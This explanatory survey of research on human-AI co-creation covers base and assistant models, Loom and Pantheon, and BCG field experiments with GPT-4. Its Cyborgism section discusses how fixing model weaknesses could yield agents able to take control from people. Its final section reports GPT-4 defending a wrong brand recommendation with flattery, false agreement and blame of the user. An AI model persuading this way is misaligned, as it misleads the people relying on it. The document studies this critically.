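# Human-AI co-creation: how people and generative models shape joint work, and how the work changes the people

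## What human-AI co-creation is and how it is studied

Human-AI co-creation is work in which a person and a generative model both contribute content or choices that shape the final result. A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or other content, usually by following an instruction or continuing something the person has made. A student who develops an essay by debating it with ChatGPT is co-creating, and so is a designer who picks one of forty generated sketches and repaints half of it.

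The finished work often doesn't show who did what. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical students. One types every word of an essay, but the model proposes the thesis and restructures the key paragraphs over twenty turns of conversation. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the model as a typist. A teacher who sees only the essays cannot tell these cases apart, and may well give the first student more credit for independence.

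### Base models and assistant models

Most of the research concerns text and uses large language models. Given some text, such a model calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. A program draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because the draw involves chance, the same opening can lead to different continuations.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two phases in which developers train these models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads. A model with only this training is called a base model. Continuing the worked solution of 347 × 28 takes some grasp of multiplication. In a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed, Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the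 same job, and he gives her a lukewarm one. A plausible continuation depends on keeping track of what each of them knows and wants.

In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its internal numbers so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely. The result is an assistant model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Given the instruction "Write a paragraph in favour of opening the library on Sundays", an assistant model writes the paragraph. A base model might do the same, or it might write another exercise question, because that is what follows such a line on many web pages. People who write with a base model therefore tend to type the beginning of the document they want and let the model continue it.

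*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes a trade-off in post-training. When sampled repeatedly, a base model produces widely varied outputs of lower quality, while the post-trained version of the same model produces better outputs that are very similar to one another. Supporters of cyborgism, a 2023 proposal to speed up AI alignment research by having people closely steer base models, like these models partly for their variety.

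### Ways of working together

An inline suggestion appears at the cursor while the writer types, and the writer accepts, changes or ignores it. Earlier systems typically offered one to three words, according to *Reactive Writers* (2026), and more recent ones offer several short replies or a single longer phrase. A longer suggestion can supply a thought instead of finishing one the writer already has.

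In drafting by chat, the person asks for a whole passage and then either requests changes or rewrites it by hand. In editing, the person writes first, and the model shortens, corrects or rephrases the text. The remaining way is to choose among several continuations that the model produces from the same starting point. The person picks one, and the process repeats from there. Some tools offer a similar choice during revision. ABScribe, which *TreeWriter* (2026) surveys, stores alternative versions of a selected passage next to the original.

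People mix these ways when a tool lets them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 100 people write a short story with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as a chat assistant, and sorted their 357 requests. Of these, 38% were for edits, 30% for full drafts, 14% for an opinion or help with the story, and only 3% for spelling or grammar. Nearly everyone (91%) asked for at least one full draft.

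A model can shape an essay without contributing any text to it, for example by helping the writer plan. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 109 papers from 2018 to 2024 and found four kinds of support: structured guidance, guided exploration, critical feedback and active co-writing. It matched these to an older theory that divides writing into planning, "translating" plans into prose, reviewing, and monitoring the whole process.

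An invented example shows how the contributions mix. A resident wants to send the local newspaper a paragraph arguing that the library should open on Sundays because people with weekday jobs can never get there.

In a tool with inline suggestions, a writer types "The library should open on Sundays because" and the tool displays "it gives families a place to go". She had meant to write about workers, but the phrase is fine, so she accepts it, adds "that costs nothing", and writes about workers in the next sentence.

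With a chat assistant, she states her position and her reason and asks for a paragraph. The draft includes her reason and adds a line about children who need somewhere to do homework and a proposal for a six-month trial. She cuts the line about homework, keeps the trial, which she hadn't thought of, and replaces "vital community hub" with "the one warm room in town".

The third time, she writes the paragraph herself and asks the model to tighten it. The model cuts it by a third and changes "the council must open the library" to "the council should consider opening the library". She reads it quickly, likes the rhythm and sends it.

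| Way of working | Element of the paragraph | Idea | Wording | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestions | Open on Sundays | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| | Families | Model | Model, then writer | Writer accepts |
| | Workers | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Drafting by chat | Open on Sundays; workers | Writer | Model | Writer keeps |
| | Homework | Model | Model | Writer deletes |
| | Six-month trial | Model | Model | Writer keeps |
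| | "The one warm room in town" | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Editing | Open on Sundays; workers | Writer | Writer, shortened by model | Writer |
| | "Should consider" | Model | Model | Writer, without noticing |

She makes the final choice in every row, so that choice is a poor guide to who shaped the paragraph. In the last row, she signs a weaker demand than the one she wrote.

Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, an automated method that breaks a goal, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, into the smallest checkable conditions ("include a rest stop after lunch") and traces each one to the remarks that introduced or prompted it. They applied it to 638 logs of programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, and models did 96–99% of the work of carrying them out. The models' share of the shaping rose as the goals became more specific. Much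 of the models' influence was indirect. In a small hand-sorted sample of conditions that users had introduced under the model's influence, 60% came after a draft or other output from the model made the user realise what was missing. Another language model assigned the labels, though manual checks put its accuracy above 90%. The researchers kept only logs of sustained collaboration, so the figures do not cover quick one-off requests.

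### From symbiosis to centaurs

People hoped to think together with computers long before generative models existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) drew on an informal study of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had plotted them. He expected a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. The CoTrace logs show a similar division of work, except that today's models also fill in many of the details.

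Licklider hoped computers would help formulate problems, whereas those of his time could only follow procedures that someone had fixed in advance. He suspected that in many operations the human and machine contributions would blend so completely that analysts would struggle to separate them. He also regarded the partnership as a stage, since machines might one day outdo the brain in most of its functions, but he expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work first. Based on an Air Force study group's estimate that capable machines would arrive in 1980, he allowed 15 years for using the symbiosis, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

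The best-known early trial was in chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, proposed that people and computers play as partners. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls the first such match, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with a computer beside each player they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, against a field that included grandmasters with strong machines. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from six games and one tournament, and the players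 picked their own methods.

Players called such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. "Cyborg" came from space medicine. Clynes and Kline (1960) coined it in *Cyborgs and Space* for a person whose body incorporates self-regulating devices, such as a pump that injects protective drugs when a sensor detects radiation. The devices were meant to work without the astronaut's attention, leaving the mind free to explore. The word now has almost the opposite sense, since a person working as a cyborg at a keyboard attends to the machine all the time.

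A study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who wrote a strategy memo with access to OpenAI's GPT-4, adopted the terms "centaur" and "cyborg" and added a third, "self-automator". *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, distinguishes the three styles by who decides what to do and who decides how to do it. A centaur makes both decisions and gives the model selected parts of the task. One consultant asked the model how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. A cyborg decides what to do but lets the model guide much of how it is done, asking questions and raising objections in a continuous exchange, so that the two contributions blend. A self-automator leaves both decisions to the model, putting all the data into one or two prompts and using the answer with little change. Walsh's *3 ways to use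 AI* quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, who chose the name "self-automator" as a warning that the habit can lead to automation over time.

### What researchers measure

The most obvious outcome to measure is quality. Graders score the work against a rubric, or experts in the field give it a single overall rating. Variety is a property of a set of works, and researchers often measure it with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. A program can use these numbers to calculate how similar two texts are. Jo and Raghavan use this method but acknowledge that nobody can say what the individual numbers stand for and that there are a great many embedding models to choose from.

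It is harder to tell whether a text still carries the writer's meaning, because researchers must compare it with something the person wrote or intended without the model. To measure changes of opinion, researchers survey writers after the task. Measuring skill properly requires a later test without the model. Researchers measure ownership through what people report. Reza and colleagues distinguish ownership, the feeling of being personally invested in the finished text and of being its source, from agency, a writer's sense of control over the process.

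The field gives more attention to testing and improving models than to co-creation itself. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, report on a workshop they organised in Seoul at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which accepted 49 of 80 submissions. They sort the papers into five directions: measures of creativity, benchmarks (standard tests for models), ways of making models more creative, authorship, and co-creation. They list 29 papers under benchmarks and more creative models, ten under co-creation and three under authorship. The organisers see this imbalance as a problem because most benchmarks test a model acting alone, and it remains unclear whether a model that scores better alone is also a better partner. They also note that human raters often disagree about creativity, and that nobody has shown that creativity tests designed for people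 are valid for models. They add that suggestions can fix a designer's thinking on the first idea to appear, which researchers call design fixation, and that a tool that improves each person's work may still reduce the variety of work across people.

### How to read an experiment

For example, Jo and Raghavan recruited 200 people online to write a short story and 400 to write a sales pitch for a camera. They randomly assigned participants to write with an AI assistant or alone. Random assignment is meant to make the groups alike on average in talent, patience and everything else, so that a difference in the results larger than luck would produce must come from the assistant. The people who wrote alone are the control group. Without them, the researchers could have seen that AI-assisted stories resemble one another, but not whether unaided stories are just as similar. The researchers also randomly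 assigned participants to be eligible for a bonus for either originality or technical quality, which made four groups of 50 for the story and four of 100 for the pitch.

An experiment's design limits what it can show. In the story experiment, writers had up to five minutes to plan before they could use the assistant, because the researchers wanted to isolate its effect on style and execution. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about where ideas come from. Jo and Raghavan criticize earlier experiments because most allowed only one way of using the model, either brainstorming or text completion, and because participants with nothing to gain from good work may have taken the first suggestion to finish sooner.

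Self-selection occurs when people sort themselves into the groups that a study compares. The consultants chose whether to work as centaurs, cyborgs or self-automators. If centaurs write more accurate memos, the style may be the cause, or careful analysts may prefer that style and would have been accurate anyway. Self-selection can also affect comparisons within a randomised experiment. Jo and Raghavan found that participants with more AI experience relied more on the model's text, but the experiment randomised access to the assistant, not experience, so this comparison shows only a correlation.

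The date of the model matters as much as the study's design, and the publication date doesn't show it. The best-known experiment with consultants, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, circulated in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). Its consultants used GPT-4. The paper on the three styles is dated December 2025, and its model is also GPT-4.

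By late 2026 people work with far stronger systems than those studied, and some findings become outdated faster than others. Those that depend on which tasks a model got wrong can stop holding with the next release. Findings about how readily people accept fluent sentences may last longer, though a better model also gives people better reason to accept what it writes. Comparisons between a human-AI team and a machine working alone are the most likely to become outdated. In the 2005 chess tournament, people with computers beat the strongest computers. In a similar tournament in 2017, a chess program finished first and the best human-computer team came third.

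## First-hand accounts from people who think and write with models

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) proposes that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, steer base models themselves instead of building AI systems to do the research for them. Kees and janus concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal. The longest piece is an appendix in which janus, a pseudonymous writer, describes working with OpenAI's GPT-3 from the summer of 2020.

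A first-hand account like this is good evidence that a way of working exists and of how it feels to the person doing it, but poor evidence of how many people work that way or whether it works better than the alternatives. People who tried the method and lost interest rarely write about it, and nobody does the same piece of thinking both with and without the model.

### The case for steering base models

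At the time, OpenAI planned to hand more and more alignment research to language models, with people mostly overseeing the results. Kees and janus thought this both wasteful and dangerous. An autonomous researcher has to be an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little help, and base models make bad agents. Their text drifts instead of moving toward a goal. They lose track of what came earlier in long documents, and one mistake makes the next more likely because it becomes part of the text they are continuing. They have no information about the present situation beyond what someone has typed in, and their output varies greatly from one run to the next.

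Developers can train these weaknesses away, but Kees and janus think each fix adds a missing capability that an agent would need to take control of the future from people. They also expected the period when an assistant is useful but not yet dangerous to be short, since a half-fixed assistant isn't much help and a fully fixed one is already a threat. They apply the same reasoning to milder designs, such as a system that carries out one order and waits for the next, or one that only answers questions, because both need most of the same fixes.

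Their alternative is to leave the model as it is and find uses for its oddities. A model that drifts can continue any line of thought. One with a short memory can look at a problem afresh, which people find hard after months of work. A model can also write as any character and reason from premises it would be absurd to believe. High variance is a nuisance in a consumer product, where the worst answers matter most, but it helps someone who wants the best of fifty attempts. The person then has to set the goal, remember where the work is going, keep it grounded in the facts, and have the judgement to discard most of the output.

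"Cyborg" here strictly means a person who has a model do some of the thinking but steers it only by their own preferences. The consultants who were later called cyborgs would not meet this definition, because they let GPT-4 do some of the steering.

Kees and janus also describe how the plan could fail. It might not work, or it might speed up only the kind of research people already do. Readers of the post supported this concern with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a model can take over a share *p* of the work, the whole job can go at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, however quick the model is. Delegating half the work can at most double the speed, and delegating 90% can make the job at most ten times as fast. One reader said they would be very surprised by a gain of even 50%.

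Another danger is that researchers build agents by accident. A designer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or aiming system, but only up to a point. The obvious next step is to add an on-board computer that corrects the course, so that the missile does some of the steering. Researchers trying to make their tools more useful may similarly let the model do some of the steering. They may also be tempted to use records of people steering a model to train one that steers itself.

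Kees and janus worried most that tools for alignment researchers would work equally well for people trying to make AI more powerful. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and ready-to-use tools, and keeping parts of the work secret if necessary. They admitted that these barriers would probably be least effective for the most useful methods.

### How a branching interface works

They had in mind Loom, a tool janus built for writing with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell had already described the idea behind it in *Multiversal views on language models* (2021). They treat a language model as a generator of many possible continuations of a story, and they built and tested an interface that lets a writer explore more than one.

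Suppose the resident who wants her library to open on Sundays tries this method. With a base model, she types the start of the letter: "I work Monday to Friday, and in nine years I have never". The tool sends this opening to the model four times, and four different continuations come back:

- "set foot in the library my taxes pay for."
- "missed a council election."
- "once seen the number 14 bus arrive on time."
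- "written to a newspaper before."

She reads all four and picks the first. Then she changes "my taxes pay for" to "at the end of my road", because she doesn't want to sound like a crank, and asks for four continuations of the edited text. The tool saves every version in a tree, including those she rejected. If the letter turns sour three paragraphs later, she can return to any earlier point, such as the line about never having written to a newspaper, and start a new branch there.

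Each choice changes the probabilities of everything that follows, so a writer who keeps choosing dry, specific sentences will soon see more of them among the options. Kees and janus value the tool for this control and also as training, since a person who has read thousands of different continuations of the same starting points learns how the model tends to react.

### How much a choice contributes

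If she writes the rest of the letter by making 20 picks, each from eight continuations, and types nothing more, information theory sets an upper limit on what she has contributed. The figures that follow are illustrative and don't measure anyone's work.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Three such questions can single out one item among eight, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. So a pick among eight carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 20 picks carry at most 60.

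Sixty bits can distinguish 2⁶⁰ paths through the tree, or roughly a billion billion, which helps explain why a person can feel in command of a text without typing any of it. But a writer can contribute as much information as all 20 picks by typing just six unlikely words. If the model gives each word a chance of one in a thousand, typing it contributes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

She reaches the ceiling only if she is equally likely to choose any of the eight continuations. If she takes the first half the time and spreads her other picks evenly over the remaining seven, the average falls to about 2.4 bits. If she always takes the first, it is zero. Reading more options raises the ceiling, but slowly. Going from 5 continuations to 100 means twenty times the reading and raises it from 2.3 bits to 6.6.

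The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its importance. Choosing between a letter for Sunday opening and a letter against it carries at most one bit, but it determines which side the letter takes. She also can't choose an argument that isn't among the eight.

### Six months with GPT-3

janus first reached GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use the model. The first continuation was usually far worse than the best of several, but each retry took about 15 seconds and the game had no way of keeping alternatives. janus saved them in linked documents, then in a diagram, and then wrote a program that ran many copies of the game at once and displayed up to a dozen continuations side by side.

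At about this point the writing improved so much that janus was at times almost convinced that the company had upgraded the model, or that the model was learning from the sessions. Neither was true, and janus credits the improvement to selection. Testimony of this kind calls for caution, because an attentive and experienced user was inclined to credit the model with something that came largely from their own choices. It must be just as easy for users to credit themselves with what the model contributed.

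In one of these stories, a character began talking about a "Loom Space" in which someone prunes and weaves timelines. janus had another character ask about it, and one branch produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time" that described the kind of interface janus wanted. janus had chosen continuations that moved toward a revelation about this problem, but had not planned for it to be a manual. janus built the tool after getting direct access to GPT-3.

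janus writes with models mostly by selecting from their output. janus generates anywhere from fewer than five to more than a hundred continuations, picks one, and usually branches again within a paragraph. janus types little, often only half a sentence or a single word at a time. The largest tree of continuations has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300. janus almost always used base models, even for technical subjects, and placed the idea under study inside a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual to see how the idea would develop. janus also used models to draft forum posts from outlines and to stage arguments with simulated alignment researchers.

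janus judged GPT-3 too weak to be of much direct help with alignment research, and the intensive period lasted only about six months. janus claims a larger indirect benefit, which was a better understanding of language models. One example is a 2020 article on why models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, written about two years before the technique became widely known. janus also mentions a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT-3 had already produced it days or months earlier. That may be true, but a tree of 10,000 pages contains a great many ideas, and people remember the ones that someone later found good.

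### Long exposure and the question of control

A commenter called Flipnash had done something similar and wished they had been warned. During long sessions, the barrier between the user's own thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. Flipnash found that this left a user open to being hurt by what the characters said, and a character may say anything with a non-zero probability. A model will also continue a despairing line of thought as long as the user does. Flipnash advised steering away from such branches and getting enough sleep.

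janus recognised the experience and had in fact designed interfaces to bring it about, on the view that a good interface should be invisible. Seeing several continuations at once had turned out to offer some protection, because each remark was visibly one of many that could have appeared. Even so, statements that felt true still had an effect. When another reader called hours of conversation with a language model dangerous, janus replied that a tree of base-model text is less likely to cause emotional attachment than a chatbot with one stable character. janus reported no psychological harm from far longer use, joking about having "always been like this". But people are not well placed to notice such harm in themselves.

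janus agreed that only psychologically resilient people should take up the practice. To the worry that users might lose themselves in an absorbing fiction, janus answered that the field would have to rely on people who cared more about alignment than about escape, and that the experience was disturbing enough to keep the real problem in view. Nobody has tested whether people can be sorted in this way, or whether being disturbed keeps anyone on task.

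Other comments addressed the definition itself. One reader objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Another expected failure to look less like a struggle between person and machine than like a new set of goals that neither had at the start. A sympathetic reader wrote that it is false to say without qualification that the human steers, because the model's passages also move the text in some direction. The arithmetic supports this reader, since a person who picks one of eight options at each step does so after the model has already excluded almost everything they might have said.

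### Pantheon

The same project later produced Pantheon, a tool that reverses the roles, with the model meant to prompt the person. *Pantheon Interface* (Kees and Vanhanen, 2024) describes how the user types a train of thought in short pieces, as in a diary, while AI characters called daemons read it and respond with questions and comments. The user is supposed to keep writing without waiting for a reply, and the finished text can be entirely the user's own.

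A daemon sees what the user has written so far but not its own earlier comments or those of the other daemons. The program picks a daemon at random, and the model then follows a fixed series of instructions. By default, it lists many possible responses and then narrows them down to one. The model therefore does the selecting, which was the person's main contribution in Loom. One user thought many of the discarded responses were better than the one that had appeared. The developers replied that they had often felt the same. They had told the model to prefer surprising comments because otherwise the daemons kept repeating themselves.

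Work on Pantheon also tested cyborgism's preference for base models, with mostly poor results. Kees and Vanhanen spent a lot of time writing openings that would make a base model behave like an interesting character. Some worked until the model received a real user's notes, which looked nothing like the opening, and then the output became nonsense. In the released version, the daemons run on an assistant model, by default GPT-4o, and a base model only predicts what the user will type next. Loom users put up with such difficulties because they are willing to adapt to the model, whereas Pantheon's designers wanted the model to adapt to the user.

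The developers found the tool useful for getting past an empty page and for keeping a train of thought going. They say that at worst it is no better than explaining a problem aloud to a rubber duck, so the natural test would be to compare it with an ordinary notebook, which they did not do.

### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for building AI that does AI research with people at every stage, from finding a problem and designing the experiment to analysing errors and writing up. They oppose the goal of AI that improves itself without people. Under their proposal, developers would use new benchmarks to measure how well models collaborate, then train them to collaborate better, as they already do for programming.

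Weston and Foerster share the dislike of autonomous researchers that Kees and janus expressed in "Cyborgism", but accept much of what the two warned against. Kees and janus wanted to leave the model's training alone and have the person choose the goals. Under Weston and Foerster's co-improvement, people and AI define the goals together. One of its stated purposes is faster progress in AI, which Kees and janus counted as a way to fail. Weston and Foerster expect the end result to be a superintelligent system that can improve itself, and they hope that people who took part in every step will have had more chances to guide it.

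They prefer collaboration because they think it is safer and faster. They say it is faster because people and AI are good at quite different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, which would eventually undermine the argument for speed, though not necessarily the one for safety.

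### When the model supplies the ideas

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described getting help with a proof from GPT-5. The model gave wrong answers, but he guided it by explaining how he knew they were wrong, and after a few rounds it produced something better. He concluded that AI "can help you get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

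Fourteen months later, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported a very different case, involving minimum spanning trees. Given a village and the cost of laying pipe between each pair of neighbouring houses, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of pipes that connects all the houses. Computer scientists already had a method that used random choices and ran in time proportional to the number of possible links. For decades they had looked for an equally fast method without randomness, and had come extremely close. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

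In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) write that the main ideas behind their solution were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the result, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers seldom gain by giving credit away, so their statement is easier to believe than most claims about who did what. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, soon adapted part of their method and needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons per link in the worst case, compared with 944 in an earlier explicit bound based on their result.

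Cyborgism's premise that the human supplies the direction was partly a factual claim and partly a recommendation. It claimed that a model can't keep to a goal through a long piece of work. This was a fair description of GPT-3, but it is no longer true of the best models, at least when the problem is precisely stated and experts can check the answer. Choosing the problem is also a form of direction, but the field chose this one decades ago.

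The recommendation was that people should supply the direction because systems that direct themselves are dangerous. The new algorithm doesn't refute that, but it shows that researchers have more to lose by following the advice, since one who steered a base model a paragraph at a time would very probably not have found it. Weston and Foerster's argument for speed has a similar problem, though this is a single success in mathematics, and answers in AI research are seldom so easy to check.

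*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) deals with splitting a network in two by removing connections with the smallest total weight, and its author explains who contributed what. The author chose the question and proved a first result for networks in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra extended the result to all networks and found a further result on the way. The idea for a second part came from a conversation with a colleague about an existing algorithm. The author asked the model to try that approach, and it quickly wrote up one step and identified the main obstacle to the rest. This collaboration is closer to Licklider's symbiosis than to Loom, because the person set the direction and the model did much of the mathematics.

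Verification may not remain a human job either. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first impressions of the paper, which she found so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. A proof-checking program had already certified the result, but she did not understand why it was true. She asked Astra what one central construction achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text. She could also imagine mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, with AI helping to check and carry out those ideas.

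## Field experiments with professionals

janus could not write the same notes twice, once with GPT-3 and once without it. A large employer can come closer to that comparison, because it can set hundreds of people the same task and give only some of them a model. In a field experiment of this kind, the participants are professionals doing something close to their ordinary work, and chance decides who gets the model.

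### Consultants with and without GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant first did a practice task without AI so the researchers could measure their ability. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, or with the same model after watching and reading material on how to prompt it. The consultants had a small stake in doing well, because the weakest 5% lost a credit that counts towards the annual bonus and supervisors heard about the best 20%.

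About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The task had 18 steps, from listing ten ideas to drafting a press release, and the researchers had checked that GPT-4 handled such steps well. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The average grade was 4.4 without GPT-4, 5.7 with it, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the training. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished about 12% more steps and worked about 25% faster. Those who had done worse on the practice task gained the most.

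The size of the gain depended on what the graders assessed. When design students with footwear experience rated only the creativity of each shoe idea, GPT-4's advantage fell from 30–34% to 12–14%. When some of these students graded all 18 answers for quality, the advantage was slightly larger than the business students had found.

The other 373 consultants had to advise the head of a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed what the figures meant. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, given all the material and a plain instruction, would recommend the wrong brand.

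| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Memo score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants in the two GPT-4 groups combined were 19 percentage points less accurate than those without access to the model. The researchers used a single case, which they had picked to mislead the model, so the figure doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks. But the result shows that experienced people don't reliably recognize such a task, even in their own line of work.

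The memo scores make this more worrying. The graders, who did not know which brand was right, judged clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. GPT-4 raised the scores of memos that recommended the wrong brand by roughly one and a half points. A wrong memo written with GPT-4 would therefore score about 7, a point above the average correct memo written without it. The estimate is rough, since only 105 consultants got the case wrong, but a chief executive who had only the memos could easily have preferred a wrong one.

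### Three styles on the same case

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) examines how people in the groups that had the model used it. The article summarises the December 2025 working paper on the three styles, in which 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to choose among three brands and write to the chief executive. These consultants are almost certainly the people in the lower two rows of the table, because those groups had 125 and 119 members, 244 in total, and the firm, the model and the case all match.

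The team sorted the consultants into three groups based on their nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model. Centaurs (14%) decided both what to do and how to do it, cyborgs (60%) fully decided only what to do, and self-automators (27%) left both to the model. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

Cyborgs used GPT-4 at every stage. They gave it a role, broke the case into parts, fed in more data and had it redo the analysis, pointed out contradictions, and argued when its conclusions differed from their own. Centaurs mostly asked for industry background or a method, and had the model polish text they had written. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of self-automators, or about 29 of the 244 consultants, changed nothing in the model's answer. They knew that researchers were watching and that the firm would grade the result.

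These two decisions allow a fourth style, in which the model decides what to do and the person decides how. None of the consultants worked this way. Candelon and colleagues conclude that professionals who let the model decide what to do tend to let it decide how as well. The setting may also have contributed, since the consultants had a fixed assignment and a chat window that only responded to prompts. Pantheon, in which AI characters raise the questions and the user does the writing, comes closer to the fourth style.

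Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones.

### Whether the style made the difference

Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage the centaur style where mistakes are expensive. This advice assumes that cyborgs would become more accurate if they switched, but the study can't establish that because the consultants chose their own styles.

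There are signs that the groups differed from the start. In interviews, some centaurs said they tried not to rely on AI too much, and some were uneasy about taking credit for its work. Such people may check their figures more carefully whatever tool they use. In the experiment as a whole, consultants who had been at the firm for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to find the right brand, and those who had solved the practice case were about 11 points more likely to. These differences are nearly as large as the 14-point drop from using GPT-4 without the training. If the centaurs were somewhat more experienced, they could therefore have done better even if their style made no difference. Everyone attempted the practice case before getting the model, so the three groups' results on it could help check this, but Candelon and colleagues don't report them.

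The groups also differed greatly in size. Centaurs made up 14 per cent of the 244 people, or about 34, so each centaur's answer moved the group's accuracy by about three points. The article ranks the styles without giving percentages, so it is unclear whether centaurs did better than the consultants who had no AI.

The choice of case matters even more, because GPT-4's own analysis led to the wrong brand, which gave an advantage to the people who used the least of it. On the shoe task, where the model's contributions were good, using less of them might have lowered the grade. The finding is better evidence about what to do when the model is wrong than about how to work in general, and the consultants had no way of knowing whether the model was wrong.

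The researchers did randomize one thing that bears on style, the training in prompting. Among consultants with GPT-4, those who received the training finished faster but were less accurate (60% against 70.6%), an accuracy gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twelve. This fits the idea that closer involvement with a misleading model reduces accuracy, but it complicates the comparison of styles. Candelon and colleagues write that the consultants were not given different instructions about how to work with the AI, but about half of them had been taught how to use it. If the training led some consultants to work as cyborgs rather than centaurs, part of the gap between the styles is an effect of the training. Comparing how common each style was in the trained and untrained groups would show whether this happened.

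### When the model defends its answer

Some of the cyborgs who chose the wrong brand had asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its confidently worded justification convinced them.

Members of the team examined this in a separate paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, they used a log of 4,339 prompts to study 72 consultants who had tried to validate GPT-4's output on the brand case. They classified the persuasive techniques in the replies and found that these built up as a consultant kept pressing. At first the replies gave more statistics and detail to support the original recommendation. After further questions, they contained apologies, flattery, and promises of greater effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the consultant still wasn't satisfied, the replies combined all kinds of appeal, and the exchange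 came to resemble a sales pitch.

The team sorted the techniques under Aristotle's three headings. Appeals to credibility included showing the calculations at length, admitting an error while presenting it as minor, and, in one reply, blaming the user ("it seems you did not provide any financial data"). Appeals to logic used precise-looking figures that supported the earlier conclusion. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the user and describing the analysis as something "we" were doing. A reply to a consultant could include "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand.

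That combination is easy to miss. People who worry about flattery from language models usually expect the model to back down, and a consultant who sees it apologise and agree may think it has addressed the objection.

The team's explanation is that developers train such models to be engaging. A simpler possible explanation is that a language model continues the text in front of it, and by the time the consultant objects, that text contains the wrong answer and the reasons for it. Kees and janus had described the same weakness in base models, where one mistake makes the next more likely. If so, asking the model to check its answer in the same conversation is a poor test even if the model isn't trained to be engaging, because the reply draws on the text that contains the error.

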